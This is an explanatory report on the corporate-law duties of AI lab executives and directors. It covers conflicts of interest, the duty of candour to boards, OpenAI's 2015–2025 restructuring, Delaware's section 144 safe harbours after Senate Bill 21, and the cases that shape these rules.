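# Conflicts of interest and the duty of candour of AI lab executives: what boards must be told in a restructuring, and how disputes are proved

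## How AI labs are governed and what a restructuring changes

AI labs, the organisations that build the most capable AI systems, are mostly corporations, and ordinary corporate law determines who runs them and whom those people must serve. When a lab changes its legal form, merges or takes on a large investor, the executives who negotiate the deal may profit from it, and the directors who must approve it learn most of what they know from those executives. A conflict of interest is a personal stake or tie that could sway someone's judgement on the organisation's behalf, whether or not it does. The duty of candour here means an executive's duty to tell the board the important facts it needs to make a decision, including the executive's own interests.

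Much of the history concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned a few days later. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had since started a competing lab, sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in August 2024. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The trial ended without a finding that Altman or Brockman had broken any duty.

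### Boards, officers and shareholders

Shareholders own a company. Their stock entitles them to a share of its value and usually to a vote on who sits on the board. The directors, acting together as the board, make the major decisions and hire and dismiss the chief executive. Officers, such as the chief executive and the president, run the business day to day and answer to the board. OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute puts every corporation's affairs under the direction of its board, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. One person can hold several of these roles, as Altman does by being both an officer and a director of OpenAI.

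Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty to act for the organisation they serve rather than for themselves. Part of this is the duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put a personal interest ahead of the organisation's. The duty of care concerns diligence. In guidance for directors of Delaware companies, the law firm MoFo describes it as a duty to gather all reasonably available material information, question it and deliberate before deciding. A fact is material if a reasonable director would regard it as significant to the decision. Open Casebook's *Introduction to Fiduciary Duties* (2024) adds that the board's judgement must be informed but need not be correct. A board can therefore take care and still approve a bad deal because an officer kept quiet about something that only the officer knew.

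Some labs, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Delaware's statute also requires directors to balance the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A PBC still has shareholders, who have a reason to watch the directors because their money is at stake.

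### Who watches a charity

A nonprofit corporation also has directors and officers, but nobody owns it, and its directors serve its charitable purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states that the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit itself, its mission and its public beneficiaries. A shareholder who suspects a company's directors of favouring themselves can vote against them, sell the stock or sue. A charity's beneficiaries can generally do none of these things, so the state attorney general acts in their place. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

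This is weaker protection than shareholders have. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) called Delaware "remarkably hands-off" towards its nonprofits and doubted that regulators had the budgets to intervene effectively. They noted that Delaware lets only a charity's members sue on its behalf, and that the members are often the directors. California allows more plaintiffs. Its supreme court ruled in 1964 that both the attorney general and a person with a special interest in a charitable trust (property given for a charitable purpose that its holders must legally respect) may sue. In her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk qualified as a donor.

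State regulators put substantial work into reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 that took just over a year, and she hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described an investigation of a year and a half in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

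### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

Much of what follows comes from the January 2026 order that sent Musk's claims against OpenAI to trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers presented these facts as undisputed unless she noted otherwise, so they are better established than allegations, though they are not findings made after a trial.

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that would not be "organized for the private gain of any person". This single charity employed the staff, conducted the research and held control. Donations funded it, including about $38 million from Musk. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could ever pay for the computing they needed.

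In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, set at 100 times the money invested for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI's corporate witness testified that the nonprofit then moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and all its employees into the subsidiary. In return, the nonprofit received a capped stake in addition to its claim to the excess. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter defending the company, OpenAI's lawyers maintain that this stake matched the fair market value of the assets, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had sought.

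The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI LP by wholly owning its general partner. In a limited partnership, the general partner manages the business and the limited partners mostly supply money, so the nonprofit could direct a business in which others held most of the profit rights. To address conflicts of interest, the partnership's documents allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might diverge. These rules caught direct holdings more easily than indirect ties. For instance, Reid Hoffman sat on the board as a non-employee while his charitable foundation was one of the first investors.

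Microsoft came in four months later, and the summary-judgment order records the terms of its three largest investments.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Ceiling on its profit rights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it profit rights, an exclusive role as supplier of cloud computing and a licence to commercialise OpenAI's technology, which later agreements widened. It never held a voting seat on the nonprofit's board. By the start of 2023, outsiders had large claims on OpenAI's profits and technology, but the nonprofit's directors could still dismiss the chief executive, as they did that November. Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024.

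In February 2022, before his dismissal, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to end the nonprofit's formal control. The first version of the restructuring that OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), the for-profit would have given the nonprofit a large block of shares in exchange for its independence. The board reversed course after talks with both attorneys general. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control and that the caps would be replaced by "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

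The recapitalisation, which changed the ownership of the business, closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's share as 26%, Microsoft's as about 27%, and that of current and former employees and other investors as 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), whichever comes first. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

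The Foundation now controls the Group through Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. This stock carries the sole right to appoint the Group's directors, a right to remove them, and a veto over changes to the mission or a sale of the company. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), written with Orson Aguilar for a coalition critical of the deal, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. That stake has grown in value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, cites a tax filing that valued the Foundation's shares at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing,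 with the timing undecided, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

### Why a restructuring breeds conflicts of interest

A restructuring decides who owns what. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion at closing, which values the whole Group at about $500 billion and each percentage point at about $5 billion. Any point the Foundation did not get went to an investor or an employee. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, as reported in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. On that view, the shortfall was at least $120 billion. OpenAI responds that independent financial advisers counselled the nonprofit's board and that the board approved the terms unanimously.

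Whether the nonprofit gains from the exchange depends on how well the business does. Under the 2019 profit cap, investors and staff had to receive an amount the order puts at "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit collected the excess. The comparison here assumes a cap of $250 billion and leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake and the new warrant. If the business eventually distributed $200 billion, the old arrangement would have paid the nonprofit nothing, and a 26% shareholding would pay it $52 billion. If the business distributed $2 trillion, the old arrangement would have paid $1.75 trillion, and the new one would pay $520 billion. The two arrangements pay the same at about $340 billion. The nonprofit therefore gains if OpenAI does moderately well, but gives up a great deal in the outcome its investors hope for. Directors need honest forecasts to judge this trade, and the forecasts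 come largely from management.

Executives' financial interests may affect which restructuring terms they find attractive. In September 2017, while the founders were debating a new legal form, Brockman wrote in private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the 2026 trial, he disclosed a stake worth about $30 billion. The law treats such a stake as a conflict of interest, even though an executive who asks that question can still give the board sound advice, because the board cannot observe the executive's reasoning and can only allow for an interest it knows about.

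Altman reportedly took no equity in the new company, but an executive's interest need not be financial. The first plan, which OpenAI announced thirteen months after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, would have released the company from the nonprofit's oversight. A chief executive gains job security from such a change whatever its merits. This one also had a business case. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Such conditions put pressure on a board to agree, and the board usually hears about them from the officers who negotiated them.

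The new structure has its own standing conflict of interest. The Foundation's directors owe their duty to a charitable mission, while the Group's directors must ordinarily weigh shareholders' returns as well, though on safety and security they may consider only the mission. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap does spare the Foundation from depending on reports from a separate board, but it also means that nine directors owe duties to both sides when the Foundation and the Group have to bargain with each other.

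### Which law governs

The law of the state of incorporation usually governs the duties of directors and officers. According to Aprill and colleagues, Delaware alone has authority over the make-up of OpenAI's nonprofit board and the nonprofit's other internal affairs. Under the memorandum with California, Delaware law also governs the directors' duties of loyalty and care. Delaware law therefore determines whether an OpenAI executive had to tell the board about a personal stake.

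California has authority over the charitable assets. Its charity-supervision statute covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI does both. California's attorney general can act if charitable property ends up serving private ends. A single transaction can raise questions about both an officer's conduct and the charity's assets, as when a conflicted officer persuades a charity to sell an asset for too little, and the boundary between the two states' powers is open to argument. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue it in their May 2025 letter, saying they were cooperating with both states' attorneys general.

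Other labs have other homes. Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada, so a dispute over what its directors owed the company starts from Nevada's rules.

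## What an executive must tell the board

In Delaware, an executive's duty of candour to the board comes from court decisions and from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. The state's corporation statute does not require officers to keep the board informed. Delaware's courts firmly accept a narrow version of the duty, under which executives must disclose their own interest in a deal. Judges and scholars disagree about a broader version, under which executives must volunteer any material fact that the board needs. At an AI lab, the narrow duty covers a chief executive's hidden stake in a supplier, but a skipped safety test may fall only under the broader one.

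### Where the duty comes from

In agency law, an agent acts for a principal, as a broker does for a client. Section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, sets out what an agent must tell the principal (quoted in O'Hare, 2019, *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors*). The agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent has reason to think the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The principal can widen or narrow this duty by instruction.

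The rule makes an exception where disclosing a fact would violate a superior duty to another person. *Senior Corporate Officers and the Duty of Candor* (Barclift, 2006) cites a Delaware ruling that an agent need not break a confidentiality agreement to inform the principal. An executive who also sits on a supplier's board may therefore have to keep the supplier's secrets, but can still tell the lab's board about the seat and recuse themselves from the decision.

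Officers are also fiduciaries under corporate law. In Gantler v. Stephens (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court expressly held for the first time that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, according to Potter Anderson's case summary, *Gantler v. Stephens*. Shareholders had accused the chief executive and the treasurer of First Niles Financial of sabotaging the board's effort to sell the company. The two allegedly never sent one bidder the documents it had requested, and the bidder withdrew. The court let the claims proceed, so the treasurer, who was not a director, had to answer for his conduct as an officer.

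O'Hare argues from Gantler that if officers owe the same duties as directors, they must speak only where silence would be disloyal. Delaware courts have not required directors to tell one another everything they know. The cases in which courts have punished silence involve disloyalty, such as when a director trades with the company for personal benefit, takes a business opportunity that belonged to it, or conceals a fraud.

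The Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, has taken a broader view. In Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo (2016), it cited section 8.11 and said that officers, as agents, must give the board the information it needs to do its job. O'Hare considers this a weak precedent because the case concerned only a shareholder's right to inspect records, neither side had argued the agency point, and the judge could have reached the same result without it.

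The Delaware Court of Chancery somewhat weakened that objection four years after O'Hare wrote, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, McDonald's head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including two rounds of coordinated complaints to the federal employment regulator, and did not report the problem to the directors. The court held that officers must look for warning signs in their own area, deal with them and report them upward. It also repeated the agency rule that an officer who has notice of facts that may affect the board's decisions must disclose them.

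This duty covers the whole company for a chief executive but may be narrower for other officers, according to McDermott's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023). Even so, an officer with credible evidence that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as another department's business.

McDonald's also has weaknesses as authority. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster wrote both it and the Yahoo opinion, so the two do not show broad agreement among judges. The Delaware Supreme Court had not yet ruled on officers' duty of oversight when Nestor (2023) discussed the case in *Distressed Governance Tracker* that spring. The Delaware Court of Chancery also did not find that Fairhurst had done what the shareholders alleged. Its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* later ended the claim on procedural grounds, because the shareholders were suing on the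 company's behalf and had neither asked its board to sue nor shown that asking would have been futile.

### The materiality test and the Haley case

Both versions of the duty cover only material facts, meaning those a reasonable director would consider important. When a board communicates with shareholders, the Delaware test is instead what a reasonable investor would consider important. Both tests are objective, so an executive's sincere belief that a fact is trivial does not make it immaterial. A fact can also be material even if directors might still have approved the deal after hearing it, because they might first have asked more questions or demanded better terms.

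In June 2020, the Delaware Supreme Court applied this test to an executive's pay in City of Fort Myers v. Haley. John Haley was chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting company that had agreed to an $18 billion merger with the insurance broker Willis. According to Potter Anderson's *City of Fort Myers General Employees’ Pension Fund v. Haley*, shareholders alleged that Haley renegotiated the merger terms without telling his board about a proposal he had received. The proposal came from a large Willis shareholder who was due to join the merged company's board, and it included a possible fivefold increase in Haley's pay.

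The shareholders had to allege that Haley had a material personal interest, that he failed to disclose it, and that a reasonable director would have regarded it as significant. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because Towers' directors already expected Haley to run the larger company and earn more for it, and the court did not think the details would have mattered to them. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal.

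Haley would collect the higher pay only if the merger closed, so he had a reason to accept terms that would get it through, even if Towers' shareholders might have done better by holding out. Directors who expected him to get an ordinary raise would not have known how strong that reason was, or that it came from someone with a stake in the other side. Had they known, they could have chosen another negotiator or supervised Haley more closely, which helps explain the reversal.

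The court was deciding only whether the case could go forward, so it assumed the allegations were true and did not find that Haley had breached a duty. The ruling meant that the defendants could not rely at that stage on the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted properly and leave their decisions alone. It also shows that an interest can be material before anyone signs a contract. If an AI lab's chief executive is negotiating with an investor who mentions a possible grant of shares, the executive has something to disclose to the board, even if the talk was informal.

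### Lies, half-truths and silence

Suppose a lab's board is considering a large contract with a chip supplier, and the lab's chief executive owns shares in the supplier. The chief executive could keep the directors from learning this in several ways, and the law is clearer about some of them than others.

The plainest breach is to tell the board falsely that no such shares exist. A knowingly false statement about a material fact breaches the duty of loyalty, even when it does not concern the speaker's own investments. O'Hare cites Hampshire Group v. Kuttner (2010), where the Court of Chancery considered officers who knew that senior managers were misreporting finances. The court explained that if such an officer certifies that he knows of no material weakness in the company's controls, he both makes a false statement and withholds material information from the board.

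An executive also breaches the duty of candour by telling the board a half-truth, a statement that is accurate but omits a material fact. For example, the chief executive might say, "I sold my shares last year," without mentioning a larger holding in a family trust. The directors would reasonably conclude that no conflict of interest remained. Barclift reads the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in Mills Acquisition v. Macmillan (1989) as forbidding officers to use their superior knowledge to mislead directors, and a selective answer can mislead them as much as a false one.

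Whether a chief executive may say nothing depends on what the silence conceals. The narrow duty clearly requires disclosure of a personal stake in the contract, as in Haley. The dispute is over facts in which the executive has no personal stake, such as a report that the supplier's chips fail under heavy use. O'Hare reads Delaware law to mean that an officer who keeps quiet about the report without a disloyal purpose has broken no fiduciary duty. Under section 8.11 and the McDonald's decision, the officer should have passed the report on.

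In the Yahoo case, a shareholder alleged that the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, asked a board committee to support a large pay package for a new executive while withholding the candidate's name, position and qualifications. The company dismissed the man she hired, Henrique de Castro, after 14 months, and he left with nearly $60 million in cash and stock. Mayer was not a party to his contract, so this was not self-dealing in the usual sense. O'Hare thinks she was arguably acting in her own interest by hiring a former colleague, in which case the narrow duty would apply to her silence. The court decided only that the shareholder could inspect Yahoo's records.

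The duty to disclose is least certain when the directors could easily have found the information themselves. Suppose the supplier's public filings list the lab's chief executive as a shareholder. The executive can argue that nobody hid anything, and that the duty of care required the directors to gather reasonably available information. But section 8.11 makes no exception for facts the principal could have looked up, and the McDonald's decision allows boards to assume that their staff are honest unless the board has grounds for suspicion. After Haley, the law firm Pillsbury advised directors to ask negotiators about conflicts of interest rather than rely on them to come forward. This is sensible practice, but it does not relieve the executive of the duty to disclose without being asked.

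An executive must probably disclose a personal interest, such as a shareholding in a supplier, even when a search would reveal it, since doing so takes one sentence. The argument for disclosure is weaker for general facts, such as widely reported news about the supplier. If the directors actually knew of the shareholding, the executive withheld nothing from them.

### Why directors may rely on officers' reports

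Section 141(e) of Delaware's statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on what its officers tell them. The legislature did not want directors to have to check every report themselves, and directors could hardly do so. According to O'Hare, the typical board of a large public company meets eight times a year, usually for a few hours. Most members work elsewhere, and before each meeting they receive a package of 200 to 300 pages. The chief executive usually reviews the package before it goes out and can decide what to omit.

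Directors have few other ways to learn what executives don't tell them. O'Hare examined the governance guidelines of the 50 largest American companies and found that only three committed to arranging informal contact between directors and officers. A junior officer who approached the board directly would have to bypass the chief executive.

The protection for directors makes candour more important. Directors who rely on an officer's false report, with no reason to doubt it, have generally met their legal duty. The company may still have made a bad decision, and the officer may be the only person who can be held responsible for it. Two experts on Delaware law, Lawrence Hamermesh and Gilchrist Sparks, inferred from section 141(e) that officers must have a duty to inform the board. O'Hare replies that the section also covers reports from outside accountants, bankers and lawyers, and that nobody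 reads it as imposing such a duty on them. The section does support the more modest point that Delaware lets boards act on information they have not verified, which works only if officers are honest.

Directors' good-faith reliance on an executive's report has limits. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, gave the board a twenty-minute presentation recommending a sale of the company and did not explain how he had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held the directors, including Van Gorkom, liable because they had not informed themselves properly. Barclift objects that the other directors had no warning against trusting his report. She thinks the court overlooked the prior question of whether Van Gorkom had breached a duty of his own by telling the board so little.

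Barclift finds the same gap in the Disney litigation. In 2005 the Court of Chancery criticised Michael Eisner, Disney's chief executive and chairman, for failing to keep the board informed when he hired his friend Michael Ovitz as president, but it found no breach. The parties had treated officers and directors as comparable fiduciaries, so the court did not consider separately what Eisner owed the board as an officer. Barclift proposes a distinct duty for chief executives and chief financial officers to give directors material information at all times, even when no vote is pending.

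Donald Langevoort was more cautious in *Agency Law Inside the Corporation* (2003). O'Hare reports that Langevoort considered agency law a "solid base" for a chief executive's duty of candour but doubted that agency law as a whole suited corporations. Barclift cites him for the point that an officer with complete discretion may owe less disclosure than one who works within defined limits. If so, a board that gives a founder complete discretion may also weaken its right to be told what the founder is doing.

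### What shareholders are entitled to know

Directors have a separate duty to inform shareholders. When they ask shareholders to vote on a merger or another transaction, they must disclose all material facts. Barclift reports that in Malone v. Brincat (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give shareholders false information breach their duty even when they are not asking for a vote. But directors who make no statement and seek no vote generally don't have to keep shareholders informed about the business, because the courts wanted to leave directors free to manage and avoid overwhelming shareholders with information.

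The board supervises the company all year, so an executive may have to tell the directors about a problem that the company can lawfully keep from its shareholders for the time being. When shareholders vote, the board's duty to inform them depends on the executive's duty to inform the board, because directors can pass on only what they know. Barclift explains that in Macmillan, officers who kept information from the board also prevented it from giving shareholders a full account.

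If an executive misleads the OpenAI Foundation's board, no shareholder vote on the Foundation's side will bring the facts out.

### Whether safety facts are material

Executives often have no personal financial interest in a safety test, so the narrow duty may not cover it. The materiality test can, because it isn't limited to financial interests. What a reasonable director would find significant depends on the board's purpose. A board whose mission is to make AI safe and beneficial has to judge whether releasing a model serves that mission, and the findings of a safety review matter to that judgement much as the price matters to a merger decision. The argument is especially strong for OpenAI Group's directors, who may consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

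On this view, a board should hear about a review that found a serious danger, an incident in which a model caused real harm, and a plan to launch before a required review is complete. OpenAI's former directors complained that they were not told about such matters. An executive would not need to report a routine update that passed its checks.

The law on ordinary companies partly supports a duty to tell the board about safety problems. Nestor lists public safety among the matters that directors and officers must keep in mind, and uses Boeing as the example. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the Court of Chancery in 2021 allowed shareholders to pursue a claim that the directors had set up no system for reporting aircraft safety issues to the board. But aircraft safety is heavily regulated, and the shareholders were suing over the company's losses. A lab might skip one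 of its own safety reviews without breaking any law or losing any money. The argument for telling its board would then rest on the lab's mission, but Gantler, Haley and McDonald's all concerned ordinary businesses.

The main objection is that no board can absorb everything a lab knows about safety. Almost any technical decision at a lab bears on safety, and a test result that looked routine in March can look like an obvious warning after an accident in June. Executives who fear blame may respond by sending the board everything. In one survey that O'Hare cites, 31% of directors said more concise reporting would improve the flow of information, but 36% wanted more frequent updates, so the remedy cannot simply be to tell boards less.

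Boards can deal with much of this problem by deciding in advance what they want to know. *Boards in Information Governance* (2020) argues that directors should actively help shape and use a company's knowledge of itself, as well as monitor its managers. O'Hare proposes a bylaw requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer to tell the board promptly everything it needs to know to do its job. Only two of the 50 largest companies, Valero and Wells Fargo, had imposed such a broad duty on their chief executives. A lab's board could be more specific and require notice of every incident above a stated severity and every launch that goes ahead over the safety staff's objections. An executive who withheld this information could not plausibly claim that the directors would not have wanted it.

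Holding an executive liable for such silence would still be difficult. Barclift reads agency law as holding agents to an ordinary negligence standard, but under the McDonald's decision an officer is liable for a failure of oversight only if the officer acted in bad faith. An officer who honestly mistook a serious incident for a minor one would probably not be liable under that standard. The board can more simply dismiss a chief executive whose reports it no longer trusts, without having to prove a breach of duty in court.

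## How a deal with a personal interest is disclosed and approved

Executives may lawfully do business with the organisations they serve, as long as people without a stake approve the deal with full information. The effect of that approval depends on the kind of organisation. In a Delaware company, a proper vote can now block most challenges without a court examining the price. In a California charity, the price must also be fair. Under federal tax law on charities, the main question is whether the charity overpaid.

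In an invented example, a lab's chief executive, who is also one of its nine directors, owns 30% of a chip supplier that wants a $200 million contract with the lab. The supplier expects a $40 million profit on the contract, so the executive's share would be $12 million.

### From disclosure to the minutes

Before any bargaining begins, the executive should tell every director the size of their stake in the supplier and what the contract would be worth to them as its owner. A true but vague statement such as "I own some shares in the supplier" could leave a director picturing a holding of 0.1%, whose share of the profit would be $40,000. The executive should also describe their own part in the deal. Section 144 of the Delaware Code, the state's main provision on conflicted deals, counts involvement in starting, negotiating or approving a deal among the material facts. If the executive buys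 more shares before the vote, the board needs to know that too.

Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, and it works best when it starts before negotiations do. A chief executive who spends months promoting a supplier in which they have a personal interest, and helps write technical requirements that only its chips meet, has already shaped the result by the time they leave the room for the vote.

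Larry Ellison withdrew earlier when Oracle, the software company he co-founded, bought NetSuite in 2016. He held about 28.8% of Oracle and was also a large shareholder in NetSuite, but he avoided discussing the deal with the committee of directors that negotiated it. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Developments in Delaware Law* (2026), this was among the Delaware Supreme Court's reasons for holding in 2025 that he had not controlled the purchase. Altman's recusals at OpenAI raise the same question of timing.

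Delaware's statute allows an interested director to attend the meeting, count towards the minimum attendance and even vote, as long as enough disinterested directors approve. The federal tax rules for charities, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), offer their protection only if the conflicted person leaves before the debate and the vote. That person may still come in to answer questions, which is useful when the executive knows more about chips than anyone else on the board.

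The remaining directors must then find out whether the lab could do better elsewhere. They can seek rival bids or commission an independent appraisal, but they should not rely on figures that the executive's own staff selected. Even independent figures can mislead if they are too general. In one of the federal regulation's examples, a university's trustees set the president's pay at 600 units because a national survey shows a range of 100 to 700. The survey does not separate universities by size or location, so it cannot justify the figure. Broken down that way, it shows that comparable universities nearby pay 200 to 300. A lab's board likewise needs quotes for chips of similar performance, in the same volume and by the same delivery date.

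Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law* notes that a charity's board might justify choosing a director's company over a cheaper bidder because of the company's quality or experience. The larger the price gap, the more confident the directors should be that these advantages are real, since outsiders will suspect favouritism.

Only the votes of disinterested directors should decide the matter. A disinterested director has no personal stake in the deal and no important tie to someone who does. The lab's president, for example, might own no shares in the supplier but still report to the chief executive, who sets the president's pay. If the board counts the president as disinterested, it may later find that the deal was one vote short of approval.

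The minutes should record the terms, the directors present, how they voted and the evidence they used. Under the federal tax rules, they must also record what any conflicted member did. The charity must prepare them within 60 days of the final decision or by the next meeting, whichever is later. A line saying that "the chief executive disclosed an interest" would be of little use in a dispute, because it would not show whether the directors had heard the figure of 30%.

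### Delaware's safe harbours since 2025

Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 144* explains that under nineteenth-century common law, a conflict of interest alone could invalidate a deal. The original section 144 removed that risk but did little more. JD Supra's *Delaware Chancery Court Clarifies That Section 144 Compliance Will Not Automatically Bestow* describes a 2018 case, Cumming v. Eden, in which the Court of Chancery held that directors who followed the section could still face a claim for breach of fiduciary duty.

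Senate Bill 21, which Delaware's governor signed on 25 March 2025, turned section 144 into a set of safe harbours. If a deal qualifies, a court cannot award damages or other relief against directors or officers because of the conflict.

| Type of deal | Approval that protects it | Without that approval |
|---|---|---|
| With a director or officer, or with a business in which one has an interest | Disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders | The deal must be fair |
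| With a controller, or giving a controller a special benefit | A committee of disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders | The deal must be fair |
| A controller takes the company private | Both the committee and the shareholders | The deal must be fair |

For an ordinary conflict, such as the chip contract, all members of the board or of a board committee must know the material facts about the interest and the deal. A majority of the disinterested directors on that body must then approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, the decision must go through a committee of at least two directors whom the board has determined to be disinterested. Shareholders can approve the deal instead, by an informed and uncoerced majority of the votes that disinterested shareholders cast.

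Under the statute, a director's interest is material if it is a benefit that shareholders in general do not receive and would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Family, financial, professional and employment ties can disqualify a director on the same basis, but being nominated by an interested person is not enough by itself.

The Delaware Supreme Court also expects the benefit to be reasonably concrete. In Maffei v. Palkon (2025), shareholders objected that directors of the travel company TripAdvisor would gain more protection from lawsuits by moving the company to Nevada. Richards, Layton & Finger report that the court considered this benefit too speculative because nobody was suing or threatening to sue the directors over past conduct.

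If a company is listed on a stock exchange and its board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, a court must also presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which the director is not a party. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". The exchange's rules test whether the director is independent of the lab, so in a deal like the chip contract, a director with a close tie to the supplier could pass. A challenger would need evidence of that tie, but the same bill narrowed shareholders' access to company records. OpenAI's directors could benefit from this presumption if the company lists its shares.

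### Controllers and entire fairness

A controller is a person with enough votes or influence to determine what a company does. Section 144 now treats a shareholder as a controller if they hold a majority of the votes, have the right to choose a majority of the board, or hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial authority and power equivalent to a majority holder's. The OpenAI Foundation appears to control OpenAI Group under this definition because it appoints the Group's directors.

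A committee that approves a controller's deal must have the power to negotiate the deal and to reject it. The board must determine that every member is disinterested, but if a court later finds that one member of a three-person committee had a conflict, the votes of the other two can still protect the deal.

When no approval protects a controller's deal, the defendants must show that both the process and the price were fair. This test, called entire fairness, is Delaware's strictest. In Weinberger v. UOP (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court called the fairness requirement "unflinching" when a defendant stands on both sides of a deal. To judge the process, a court would consider who started the deal, who negotiated it and what the directors knew. Defendants can still win, as Musk did over Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, but they seldom get the case dismissed early and may have to go to trial.

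If an executive who is not a controller misses a safe harbour, the court applies this test only after finding a reason to set aside the business judgment rule, for example that most of the directors who approved the deal stood to gain from it. Concealment can also be a reason, as in the Haley case.

Even an approved deal remains open to some challenges. Shareholders can ask a court to stop a deal that breaks the company's charter or an agreement with a government authority. This exception could matter to OpenAI because it made commitments to two attorneys general. Outsiders who knowingly helped a director breach a duty can also be sued.

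### The 2026 ruling on Senate Bill 21

Six weeks after the bill became law, Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the new law. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset related to an Idaho wind project. A committee of directors approved the deal at $107 million, and the price was $117 million when it closed. The minority shareholders never voted on the deal.

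Under earlier law, the court would have applied the entire fairness standard because the minority shareholders did not vote on the deal. In MFW, a 2014 case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controller buying out the other shareholders could get business judgment review only by using both an independent committee and a minority vote. Its 2024 Match decision extended this requirement to other deals that gave a controller a special benefit. Senate Bill 21 kept the requirement for going-private deals but made either safeguard enough for the others, so the committee's approval alone might defeat Rutledge's claim.

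In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*, decided on 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected Rutledge's argument that the bill unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies. The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear these claims and decide whether a deal meets the safe harbour's conditions, and that the legislature may change the substantive law that the court applies. The legislature had done so before, for instance by letting companies shield directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care.

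Rutledge also objected that the bill applied to deals made before its passage. The court doubted that a shareholder had a protected right to the old standard of review, and held that the legislature had a legitimate purpose in any case. The new rules therefore cover earlier deals, except where a lawsuit was pending or complete by 17 February 2025.

Supporters of the bill feared that companies would leave Delaware. Potter Anderson, which represented the state in the case, describes concern that Delaware would lose both its position as the leading corporate home and the fees that companies pay. Another argument for the bill is that, under the entire fairness standard, even defendants who gave the company a good deal might have to pay for years of litigation to prove it.

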